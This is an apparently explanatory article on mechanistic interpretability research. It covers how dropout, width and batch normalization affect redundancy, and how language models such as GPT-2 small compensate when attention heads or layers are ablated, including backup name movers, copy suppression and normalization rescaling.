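A hand-built network shows why copying helps XOR less than COPY. One ReLU neuron computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first. ReLU sets negative results to 0, so the first neuron is active only for the inputs 1 and 0, and the second only for 0 and 1. Their sum is the correct answer in all four cases. Deleting either neuron makes the network get one of the four cases wrong.

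If all four cases are equally common, each neuron alone carries 0.31 bits about the answer, while the pair carries the full bit. The remaining 0.69 bits are synergistic and disappear if either neuron is lost.

Suppose a layer has ten neurons. A COPY network needs only one signal, so all ten neurons can carry it, and the network still works after losing any nine. An XOR network needs two signals, so it has to split the neurons between them, five for each, and deleting all five copies of either signal breaks it. Redundancy still protects XOR, but a function that combines several signals needs more neurons for the same protection.

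The trained networks didn't necessarily use this solution. Proca and colleagues suggested that synergistic neurons may matter more because they jointly encode more information, because the task requires combining inputs, or because losing one neuron disrupts information it holds jointly with many others. They left separating these explanations to future work. They also cautioned that results from networks with tens of neurons may not hold for larger ones.

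Writing code or answering a question also requires combining many pieces of information, so these abilities are presumably more like XOR than COPY. But a large model has far more room for copies.

### Tolerance up to the drop rate

Dropout gives a network no reason to make more copies than it needs during training, so Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that it would make just enough to withstand the drop rate and would remain vulnerable to larger losses.

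Suppose a piece of information is copied in three units. At a drop rate of 0.1, dropout removes all three copies in one training step out of 1,000. At a drop rate of 0.3, it takes six copies to get the risk that low. If an experimenter deletes 80% of the units at random, a piece with three copies has a 51% chance of disappearing, and one with six copies has a 26% chance. A network that relies on thousands of separate pieces would do badly in either case.

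Morcos and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others learned randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The researchers then set more and more units to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

All the networks lost very little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the drop rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail. The networks trained on true labels were much more robust, and their robustness was about the same at all three drop rates.

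This suggests that the networks tolerated larger losses mainly because of the task. Images of real digits share patterns, and a network that has learned these patterns can rely on far fewer separate pieces of information than one that has memorised the label of every image. But the experiment compared three drop rates without including zero, so it doesn't show how much dropout contributed to the robustness of the networks with true labels.

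If the result carries over to language models, dropout would protect memorised facts only against the loss of a fairly small share of units. A drop rate of 0.1, which was common in early Transformers, would protect a fact against the random loss of about a tenth of the units. The fact would be less likely to survive the loss of the particular units that store it.

### Batch normalization and selectivity

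Like dropout, batch normalization affects how well a network tolerates ablation. It rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread within every batch of training examples. Morcos and colleagues trained image-recognition networks with and without it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation.

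Their units were also less selective. (In these networks, a "unit" was a feature map, which applies the same detector across the whole image.) The measure of selectivity was

(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two).

A unit whose activation averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class. Many units had high scores without batch normalization. Adding it made the scores much lower, but units carried more information about the classes overall.

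Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity in networks trained with and without batch normalization but reported no such comparison for dropout, so their results don't show whether dropout lowers selectivity. A selective unit also isn't necessarily important. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095 in the MNIST networks and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the negative value came mostly from the early layers. Clusters of near-identical units would help explain such results, since a unit in a cluster can be very selective and still dispensable.

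### Zeros are familiar to a network trained with dropout

Morcos et al. and Proca et al. both ablated units by setting them to zero, as dropout does. Training with dropout therefore gives later layers a chance to learn to cope with zeroed units. In a network trained without dropout, zeroing units may cause more of what Li and Janson called spoofing, where the replacement value itself disrupts later layers.

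A network trained with dropout might therefore lose less performance under zero ablation even if it had no more copies than another network. Mean or resample ablation would help separate the two explanations.

Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation in CIFAR-10 networks. Zeroing did significantly less damage, whereas in GPT-2 small it typically did more. This may be because ReLU units in the image networks often output zero already. But the comparison wasn't between networks trained with and without dropout, so it doesn't show how much of dropout's apparent protection comes from encountering zeroed units during training.

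### Redundancy from width alone

Networks can also become more redundant by getting wider. Casper, Boix and colleagues, in *Frivolous Units* (2021), trained networks at a quarter to four times their usual width. They looked for redundant units, whose activity was a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the same layer, and prunable units, which could be deleted with almost no change to the output. They estimated the number of prunable units by ablating random sets of units and finding how many they could remove before 20% of the network's answers changed.

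One comparison used AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. Some versions used dropout, weight decay or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), some used all three, and some used none. Each doubling of the width multiplied the number of prunable units by an average of 2.7 to 2.9 and the number of redundant units by 2.2 to 2.4. Both numbers therefore grew faster than the width in every version, with or without these methods.

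Dropout and the other methods had only modest effects on these trends. The multipliers describe growth, so dropout could still add some surplus units at every width. But the multipliers show that a wide network can have plenty of redundancy without dropout. Doimo and colleagues found duplicate neurons only in networks trained with regularization. Both findings can hold because being a weighted sum of other units is a much looser requirement than being a copy of one.

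Redundant units aren't always prunable. Suppose two units always have the same activity, and the next layer adds 100 times the first and subtracts 99 times the second, so together they contribute 1 times their shared activity. The units are redundant because each carries the same information, but deleting the first changes the contribution to −99 times the activity, and deleting the second changes it to 100 times. Casper and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that units can be redundant without being prunable.

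Dropout would heavily penalize two identical units with outgoing weights of 100 and −99. If each unit's incoming weights have length 1, the penalty from the linear theory is (100² + 99²)λ, or 19,801λ. Giving each unit an outgoing weight of one half produces the same output for a penalty of only 0.5λ. So in a wide network, dropout may do more to make redundant units interchangeable than to create redundant units.

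When Casper and colleagues widened AlexNet, more of the extra width went into prunable units if the starting weights had low variance, and more went into redundant units if they had high variance. Two networks trained without dropout can therefore differ in how well they tolerate deletion just because their starting weights were drawn differently.

### Editing facts in BERT

Among language models, the matched comparison closest to a removal test is an editing experiment by Liu and colleagues. They pretrained BERT models at drop rates of 0 and 0.1 on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then tried to change facts the models had learned. They also trained Pythia models, which predict the next token, with and without dropout, but didn't run the editing experiment on those.

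A fact in this experiment consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. Liu and colleagues shuffled the objects within each relation, so the new target for the capital of France might be Rome. They trained the edits on some phrasings of a fact and tested them on others. Dropout was off in all the models during editing.

The experiment used two editing methods. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) changes the model's weights. It takes the gradient that ordinary training would use to teach the new answer, and an auxiliary network turns this gradient into an edit of the MLP weights that should change the chosen fact and leave unrelated ones alone. ReFT (representation fine-tuning) leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. Here, it adjusted the activity at the first and last tokens in four layers,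 along only four directions in each layer.

After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often in the models without dropout. The difference was statistically significant, although Liu and colleagues described these models as only "slightly more editable". ReFT worked about equally well with and without dropout.

Liu and colleagues hypothesized that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit to one copy leaves the others unchanged. They didn't count or locate any copies. They avoided the usual methods for locating facts because other researchers had found that the results depended too much on the input.

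They explained the ReFT result by noting that ReFT edits separate directions in the model's activity, so the distance between stored copies matters less. A simpler explanation is that ReFT can override an answer after the model has retrieved it, in which case the number of copies in the weights wouldn't matter much.

The models without dropout may also have been easier to edit with MEND because they were better language models in general. Liu and colleagues did not test for the copies by ablating the neurons that produce a fact under one phrasing. If the copies exist, the fact should remain available under another phrasing more often in the dropout model than in the model without dropout.

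An edit to a fact can succeed by making the new answer stronger without removing the old one from the weights. Selective pruning, which other researchers have tried on OPT and Pythia models, tests removal more directly.

### Unused directions in Pythia

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that were identical except for dropout in the residual stream. They examined the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream state into a score for each possible next token.

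The singular values of a matrix like this measure how much it stretches different directions of its input. A direction with a singular value near zero has almost no direct effect on the scores. The model trained with dropout generally had lower singular values than the model trained without it, and the gap was largest for about the ten smallest. The dropout model therefore had a more distinct set of directions with almost no direct effect on the scores.

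Stolfo and colleagues expected this because dropout gives a model an incentive to store information redundantly. For example, suppose the residual stream carries the same number in two places, and the matrix gives each a weight of one half. The score rises by 1 if both numbers rise by 1, but it doesn't change if one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, so the copying has created a direction with no effect on the score. The researchers didn't measure redundancy in the two models, so the connection remains a hypothesis.

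The model uses the ignored directions to adjust its confidence. Before applying the unembedding matrix, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. "Entropy neurons" write mostly to the ignored directions, which makes the residual stream larger. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4, 0) and the third direction is ignored. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8 in the first two directions. If an entropy neuron adds 12 in the third direction, the length becomes 13, and the first two values shrink to about 0.23 and 0.31. The scores move closer together, so the model becomes less confident, but their order hardly changes.

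Entropy neurons have an unusual specialized role, regulating a model's confidence with little influence on which token it ranks highest. Stolfo and colleagues suggested that they are more common in models trained with dropout. If so, dropout may encourage this specialized kind of neuron as well as making information redundant.

But the singular values came from a single pair of models, and the researchers didn't report comparing the number or strength of entropy neurons in the two. Dropout also isn't necessary for such neurons. They were prominent in LLaMA 2 7B, from a model family with no reported use of dropout.

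### Small networks and imperfect matches

Matched training runs can show that dropout caused a difference. GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in their use of dropout, but also in size, design and training data, so a difference in redundancy between them could have many causes. Training otherwise identical networks with and without dropout rules out most of these. Repeating the runs, as Lange and colleagues did nine times for each setting, also shows how much results vary by chance.

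Even networks with the same design and training data may differ in ability. Liu and colleagues' models performed worse with dropout, and Morcos and colleagues' networks trained on shuffled labels learned more slowly and reached worse solutions at higher drop rates. A function may be easier to damage simply because the network learned it less well. Comparing networks at equal performance would help, but would usually mean training them for different lengths of time.

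Most of the networks were also small. Proca and colleagues' standard networks had 20 hidden neurons, Lange and colleagues' had 128, and those in Morcos and colleagues' dropout experiment had 4,096. The language models in which Li and Subramani found specialized neurons had hundreds of thousands. In the linear theory, dropout's effect on specialization depends on the number of units, so results from 20 neurons could easily fail to hold in larger networks.

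The language models in the matched comparisons were much larger, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Stolfo and colleagues compared the effects of deleting units from models trained with and without dropout. A direct test would be to take one model of each kind, with similar ability, delete the units that matter most for one function, and measure the damage to that function and to others. If dropout makes a function harder to remove, removing it from the model trained with dropout should require deleting more units or doing more damage to other functions.

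## What happens when part of a trained language model is switched off

Most of the evidence on ablation in language models comes from switching off individual parts of models that have already been trained. This often has very little effect. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time. For four of those eight, removal improved the translation score.

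If removing an attention head has no effect, the head may have been doing nothing, or other parts of the model may be compensating for its loss. To find out which, researchers needed a task simple enough to trace through the whole model.

### A circuit for choosing a name

GPT-2 small can continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and worked out which attention heads were responsible. Li and Janson later used the task to compare ablation methods.

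They measured performance by the gap between the model's scores for the two names. A score, or logit, is the raw number a model assigns to each possible next word before converting these numbers to probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56. A gap of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

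Of the model's 144 heads, 26 do most of the work, in three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to turn later attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To find the heads in the last step, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, while keeping all the other heads from reacting. Three heads stood out for raising the right name's score. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to that name. In a simulation where a name mover attended only to one name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the right name's score.

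Each step seemed to have several heads doing the same job, so the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name is right. To their surprise, the gap fell by only 5%.

When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output. They called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Only four of these closely resembled the original name movers. Of the others, two attended equally to both names, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

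In a more recent measurement, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found a gap of 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating the three name movers reduced it by 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The two heads that lower the right name's score also helped preserve the gap, because they lowered that score less once the name movers were gone. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed 39% of the compensation to these two heads.

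### Measuring self-repair

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final score of a word is roughly a sum of contributions, one from each component. A head's own contribution to this sum is its direct effect. If nothing else reacted, ablating a head with a direct effect of 1.0 would lower the score by 1.0. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between this expectation and what actually happens:

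self-repair = change in the output score − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the score of "Mary", and ablating it reduces its contribution to 0. If the score falls by only 0.4, self-repair is −0.4 − (−1.0), or 0.6. Later parts of the model have made up 60% of the loss. Other outcomes are possible for the same head:

| Change in the score | Self-repair | Interpretation |
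|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 1.0 | Complete repair |
| +0.2 | 1.2 | Overshooting |
| −1.3 | −0.3 | Further damage downstream |

In the last case, later components do worse without the head, perhaps because they relied on information from it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage rather than negative repair.

The formula gives a net figure, so it can hide compensation. If later components lose 0.5 because they lack information and gain 1.1 by compensating, the formula gives only the difference, 0.6. It is also of little use for heads that matter mainly through their influence on other heads. The heads that detect the second "John" are important but don't write the answer themselves, so their direct effect is a poor measure of what the model loses without them.

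The measured self-repair also depends on the replacement output. If that output contributes 0.1 to the score of "Mary", the head's direct effect falls by only 0.9, and the same 0.4 drop in the score gives a self-repair of 0.5. With resample ablation, the replacement usually comes from unrelated text and contributes close to nothing, so the head's original direct effect is a good approximation of the direct effect lost.

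### The Hydra effect

The name-completion task is narrow, and GPT-2 small is a small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output at the last position in the prompt with its output on another prompt. The results depended heavily on the choice of substitute prompt, so they repeated each ablation with 15 of them.

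For each layer, they compared two measures of importance for the word that the intact model ranked highest. The direct effect was the layer's own contribution to the word's score, and the total effect was the change in that score when they ablated the layer and let later layers react. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

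A layer's direct effect was only weakly correlated with the damage caused by removing it, except in the late layers. Ranking the layers by one measure would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by the other.

McGrath and colleagues then measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top word's score, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the top word's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

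In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the score by only 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance across prompts. This 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the score later layers restored.

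By contrast, the early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage, presumably because many later layers depend on their output. Self-repair therefore can't be the only reason the two measures are weakly correlated.

Ablating a whole layer is also imprecise because it removes many heads at once, including any backups in the same layer. A later layer that restores the score of "baseball" may not restore other information that the ablated layer supplied. McGrath and colleagues noted that they would need to ablate several layers together to find out whether it does.

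### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when only one head is missing and the text isn't chosen for a particular task. They ablated individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models by replacing each head's output with its output on other text. For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they generally used a million tokens from The Pile, Pythia's training data.

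A typical attention head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of every model they tested showed self-repair on these tokens. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

Self-repair appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This model runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no block comes after the last layer's heads, and the repair there can only come from the final normalization step.

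The averages hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for some of the heads in Pythia-410M and found that the same head could show almost no repair on one token and far more than its original direct effect on another. When repair exceeded the direct effect, the model gave the correct token a higher score without the head than with it. For some heads that made substantial contributions, the direct effect on a token hardly helped to predict how much the score would change when the head was removed.

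McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly weak relationship for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda thought that removing so much at once might be the cause, but the relationship was still noisy when they removed single heads. A rule such as "every late head is 70% repaired" doesn't fit their results.

They also avoided summarizing self-repair as a single percentage of the direct effect, because that percentage can be absurdly large when the direct effect is small. If a head contributes 0.01 and the score rises by 0.05 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average.

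Rushing and Nanda noted informally that they didn't seem to find self-repair in heads that attend to the previous token, or in induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. They suggested that nearly every prompt may need these basic operations, so the model has heads dedicated to them.

### Whether self-repair needs dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the backup heads, since it trains a model to work with missing parts. GPT-2's dropout doesn't remove whole heads, but it can have nearly the same effect on a name mover. With the default settings in Hugging Face's code, dropout cuts each of a head's attention links with probability 0.1 at every training step. A name mover that loses its link to "Mary" can't copy that name. All three name movers would lose this link only once in 1,000 times, but at least one would lose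 it about 27% of the time, so a backup would often be useful.

But self-repair doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model that DeepMind trained without any form of dropout, including methods that drop whole layers. They say this disproves Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The finding does rule out dropout as the general explanation, but dropout may still have created or strengthened the particular backups in GPT-2 small.

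Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in LLaMA, whose developers report no use of dropout. This is further evidence that self-repair doesn't generally depend on dropout. McDougall and colleagues found that heads like the two that lower the right name's score also occur in models trained without dropout, although they were weaker in larger models. At least one source of self-repair therefore doesn't depend on dropout.

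The residual stream may explain part of the robustness. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites an earlier finding by Veit and colleagues that image-recognition networks whose layers add to a running total could lose a layer without much harm, even when no layers had been dropped during training, but similar networks without the running total could not. The 2023 paper repeated the test on a Transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other single layer made the model's predictions only very slightly worse. This result shows tolerance rather than self-repair, because a layer can also be dispensable if it contributes little.

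Even if self-repair doesn't require dropout, dropout might strengthen it. The most direct attempt to test this is an informal experiment described in the online discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*. GPT-Neo is about the same size as GPT-2 small, and participants recalled that its developers had trained it without dropout. One participant gave it ten random tokens followed by the same ten, and looked at four attention heads in layer 6 that attended to the tokens needed to continue the repetition.

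Ablating one of these four heads made the model's predictions worse, while ablating any of the other three made them better. But once the first head was gone, ablating the other three made the predictions worse, which suggests that they were compensating for its loss. The experimenter had the impression that compensation still occurs without dropout, "just to a lesser extent".

That impression is weak evidence about dropout because GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 small in other ways, and participants called it unusual. For example, turning its intermediate states into predictions gives mostly nonsense, while this works fairly well in GPT-2. According to the discussion's title, GPT-Neo also completes names by combining MLP layers, so its heads may not be comparable to GPT-2's name movers.

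A larger comparison, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), points in the opposite direction. It examined what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the layer before it had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, and the researchers tentatively linked its absence to the dropout blocks in these models' designs.

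This matters for self-repair because, when Patrawala and colleagues subtracted a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that contribution and, especially early in the model, added something in the same direction. If dropout discourages this kind of correction, it could remove one source of self-repair. But the seven families differ in many ways besides dropout, and a dropout block in a model's design doesn't show what drop rate its developers used. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the compensation may be unrelated to the correction they found in intact models.

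No published study appears to have compared self-repair in models that differ only in dropout. Liu and colleagues trained and released versions of Pythia with drop rates of 0 and 0.3, which would be suitable for this comparison. Researchers could ablate heads with similar direct effects in both versions and measure self-repair with Rushing and Nanda's formula.

Even if self-repair is common without dropout, it is odd that training would produce it, since nobody ablates a model in normal use and protection against ablation seems to use parameters for no benefit. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training may sometimes break a component by accident, and that this "natural dropout" would favor robustness, but they didn't test the idea. Another possible explanation is that backups have other functions. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also move names in ordinary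 text when the main name movers are intact. Two heads can therefore look redundant on one kind of sentence even though both are needed elsewhere.

### What ablation can establish

An ablation shows how a trained model behaves when one component's output is set to a particular value. If the model still completes the task, the original output wasn't necessary under those conditions, but the component may still have been active in the intact model. The name movers were mostly responsible for writing the right name, but removing them made little difference.

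One way to reduce this problem is to switch off every component in a group except one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) ablated heads in a Transformer's second layer one at a time, then turned off every head in that layer except one. The second test showed more clearly how much each induction head could contribute. In the toy network with three duplicate units, it would show that any one of them is enough to write code. This method can still miss functions that need several components together.

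To test more strictly whether they had found all the relevant heads, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the whole model and from their 26-head circuit. If the circuit is complete, both should then perform about equally well. They did when the removed heads were random sets or whole groups, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. This means that the circuit, even with the backup heads included, left out something that could keep the model working.

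Partial self-repair may not be a serious problem if the question is only whether a head matters at all. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest. If one head contributes 5 and another 0.05, a repair of 70% reduces the first head's apparent importance to 1.5, which is still 30 times the second head's contribution. Borderline cases are harder, especially if self-repair compensates for one head much more than another.

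The bigger worry is that ablation may put the model into a state that no input could produce, in which case the reaction of later layers may reveal little about how they normally work. This is a form of what Li and Janson called spoofing. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after finding that part of the effect came from the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream and has no special role in repair. When they set one of the last heads in Pythia-160M to zero, the correct token's score sometimes rose, even where the head had been contributing positively. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalization fixed.

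Replacing a neuron's output with its mean or its output on another prompt doesn't solve the problem completely, because the same replacement can have different effects on different prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, illustrate this with models that judge whether statements are true. They compare a neuron's output on true and false versions of the same statement, and treat the difference as its signal. On their scale, 1 means the signal is intact, 0 that it is gone, and −1 that it is reversed.

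Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, and its signal is the distance from the midpoint, 4. Replacing the output with 4 would remove the signal. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with the neuron's average, here 5, leaves half the signal on the true statement (0.5 times the original). Zero ablation reverses that signal and doubles its size (−2 times). On the false statement, where the output is normally low, zero ablation doubles the signal without reversing it (2 times). An experimenter who sets this neuron to zero might think they have removed its information, but they have exaggerated the evidence that both statements are false.

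Control experiments can show whether compensation is a reaction to any large disturbance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, the damage they caused and how much they changed the model's output. The score for picking out the known backups was about 0.94 when the name movers were removed, but averaged 0.40, no better than chance, when the matched sets were removed instead. The backups were therefore responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

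In a second test, the researchers checked whether this response kept the model working. They removed the name movers and held the heads their method had identified as backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't react. The gap between the two names then fell sharply.

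## Competing explanations of self-repair

Holding the backup heads at their intact outputs showed that their reaction matters, but not how they react. The score rises when a head either makes a new contribution to the answer or stops suppressing it. Rushing and Nanda's formula includes both in self-repair, along with changes in the final normalization step that involve no head.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has a single cause, the opposition between components that already exists in the intact model. Researchers have tested most of the candidate explanations on GPT-2 small's name-completion task, where the results suggest a mixture of causes.

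### Rescaling by the final normalization step

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, because components that favour the same next token tend to write in similar directions. The divisor then shrinks to S′, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

For a head with nothing after it except this normalization, Rushing and Nanda derived the formula

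change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes S/S′ 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor makes up more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole score, of which the head supplied only a thirtieth.

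Among the 2% of tokens where a last-layer head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, ablating the head shrank the normalization divisor on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across several models, normalization compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, averaged over many layers.

That figure is rough. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% so that extreme values wouldn't dominate, and they treat the result as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement. They also say that normalization explains at most 30% of self-repair, which is different from 30% of the direct effect. If a head contributes 1.0 and later parts of the model restore 0.6, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, or half of the repair, while 30% of the repair is 0.18.

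Rescaling also can't restore a lost ability, because it multiplies every token's score by essentially the same factor. Suppose the correct name, "Mary", leads "John" by 2 points. If an ablation removes 1.5 points, rescaling turns the remaining 0.5 into 0.51. If it removes 2.5, rescaling turns −0.5 into −0.51, and the model still gets the name wrong. The effect looks large when researchers measure one token's score but small when they measure the gap between two tokens' scores.

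Normalization therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the repair in the name task, and a direct test supports this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reran the ablations with every normalization divisor in GPT-2 small fixed at its value in the intact model. The eight known backup heads still showed 81% of their original growth in importance. The average growth of the other heads fell below zero, so the backups stood out more clearly.

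### Components that stop suppressing

One of the two heads that lower the right name's score is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or head 10.7 (researchers number both from zero). McDougall and colleagues found that its main job is copy suppression, which works as follows:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
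2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

This improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, where repeating a word is often a mistake. In the name task, however, the repeated word is the right answer, so the head lowers the right name's score. Once the name movers are removed, the head has much less of a prediction to suppress and stops lowering that score. The model recovers some of its lead even though no other head has taken over the name movers' function.

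McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's weights. For 85% of GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten that the head suppresses most. For 96%, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text. This is unusually complete evidence about what a single head does, though it doesn't explain how strongly the head acts in different contexts.

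To measure how much of the self-repair came from suppression, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the gap between the names before and after ablating the name movers. The 39% mentioned earlier is the two suppressing heads' share of the total change. Other heads had little negative effect in the intact model but began to support the right name after the ablation. They concluded that these other heads work by a different mechanism.

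Rushing and Nanda found something similar to copy suppression in individual neurons. Some neurons erase part of a head's signal, and ablating the head ends this erasure, an effect they call anti-erasure. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions. The score falls by only 0.3, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7.

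Researchers looked for self-repair in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M after ablating an attention head just before that layer. For each token, they identified the neuron that compensated most for the head's lost effect. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

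Picking the most helpful neuron after seeing the results makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change by small amounts that mostly cancel out. The helpful neurons also vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so there was no fixed group of erasing neurons to delete.

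Suppression also helps explain why training would produce self-repair at all. Copy suppression reduces the model's errors on ordinary text, which is enough for training to preserve it, with self-repair as a side effect.

### Heads that wait for others to fail

The heads that began to support the right name need another explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work by detecting what still needs to be done. An early component might write a signal that a name has to be moved. The first head able to move the name does so and marks the task as done. If that head is missing, the task is not marked as done, so a later head moves the name instead. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis.

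Two of their observations support the hypothesis. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names. They also found that some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, as expected if that output indicates that a task is done. But they present the hypothesis as speculative, and it doesn't fit circuits in which different heads have to carry out different steps in order.

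*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a way to search for such backups when a researcher already knows the primary heads, meaning the ones that normally do the job. Each remaining head gets a score in four steps:

1. Ablate the head on its own and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change.
2. Ablate the primary heads together, then ablate the candidate head as well, and record the further change.
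3. Reduce each set of changes to one number, V, which is their variance across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities.
4. Subtract the V from step 1 from the V from step 2.

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "Mary", with a probability of 0.8, and "John", with 0.2. If ablating a head lowers the score of "Mary" by 1 and doesn't change the score of "John", V is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1², or 0.16. If ablating the same head lowers "Mary" by 2 once the name movers have been removed, V is 0.64, and the head's score is the difference, 0.48. A head with the same V in both cases scores zero, even if V is large.

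### What the intact model can hide

The paper proves that some backups are invisible to methods that examine each component separately in the intact model. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. Suppose the right token's score is

q + (1 − q) × b,

where b is the backup's output and normally equals 1. In the intact model, q is 1, so the score is 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating the backup has no effect, and neither does a small change to its output.

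Now add another component that also outputs 1 but isn't connected to anything. In the intact model, it and the backup have the same output, the same influence on the score (none) and the same ablation effect (none), so any method that relies only on these three properties must rate them equally. Once the primary heads are removed, the score equals b, and ablating the backup lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating the unconnected component still has no effect.

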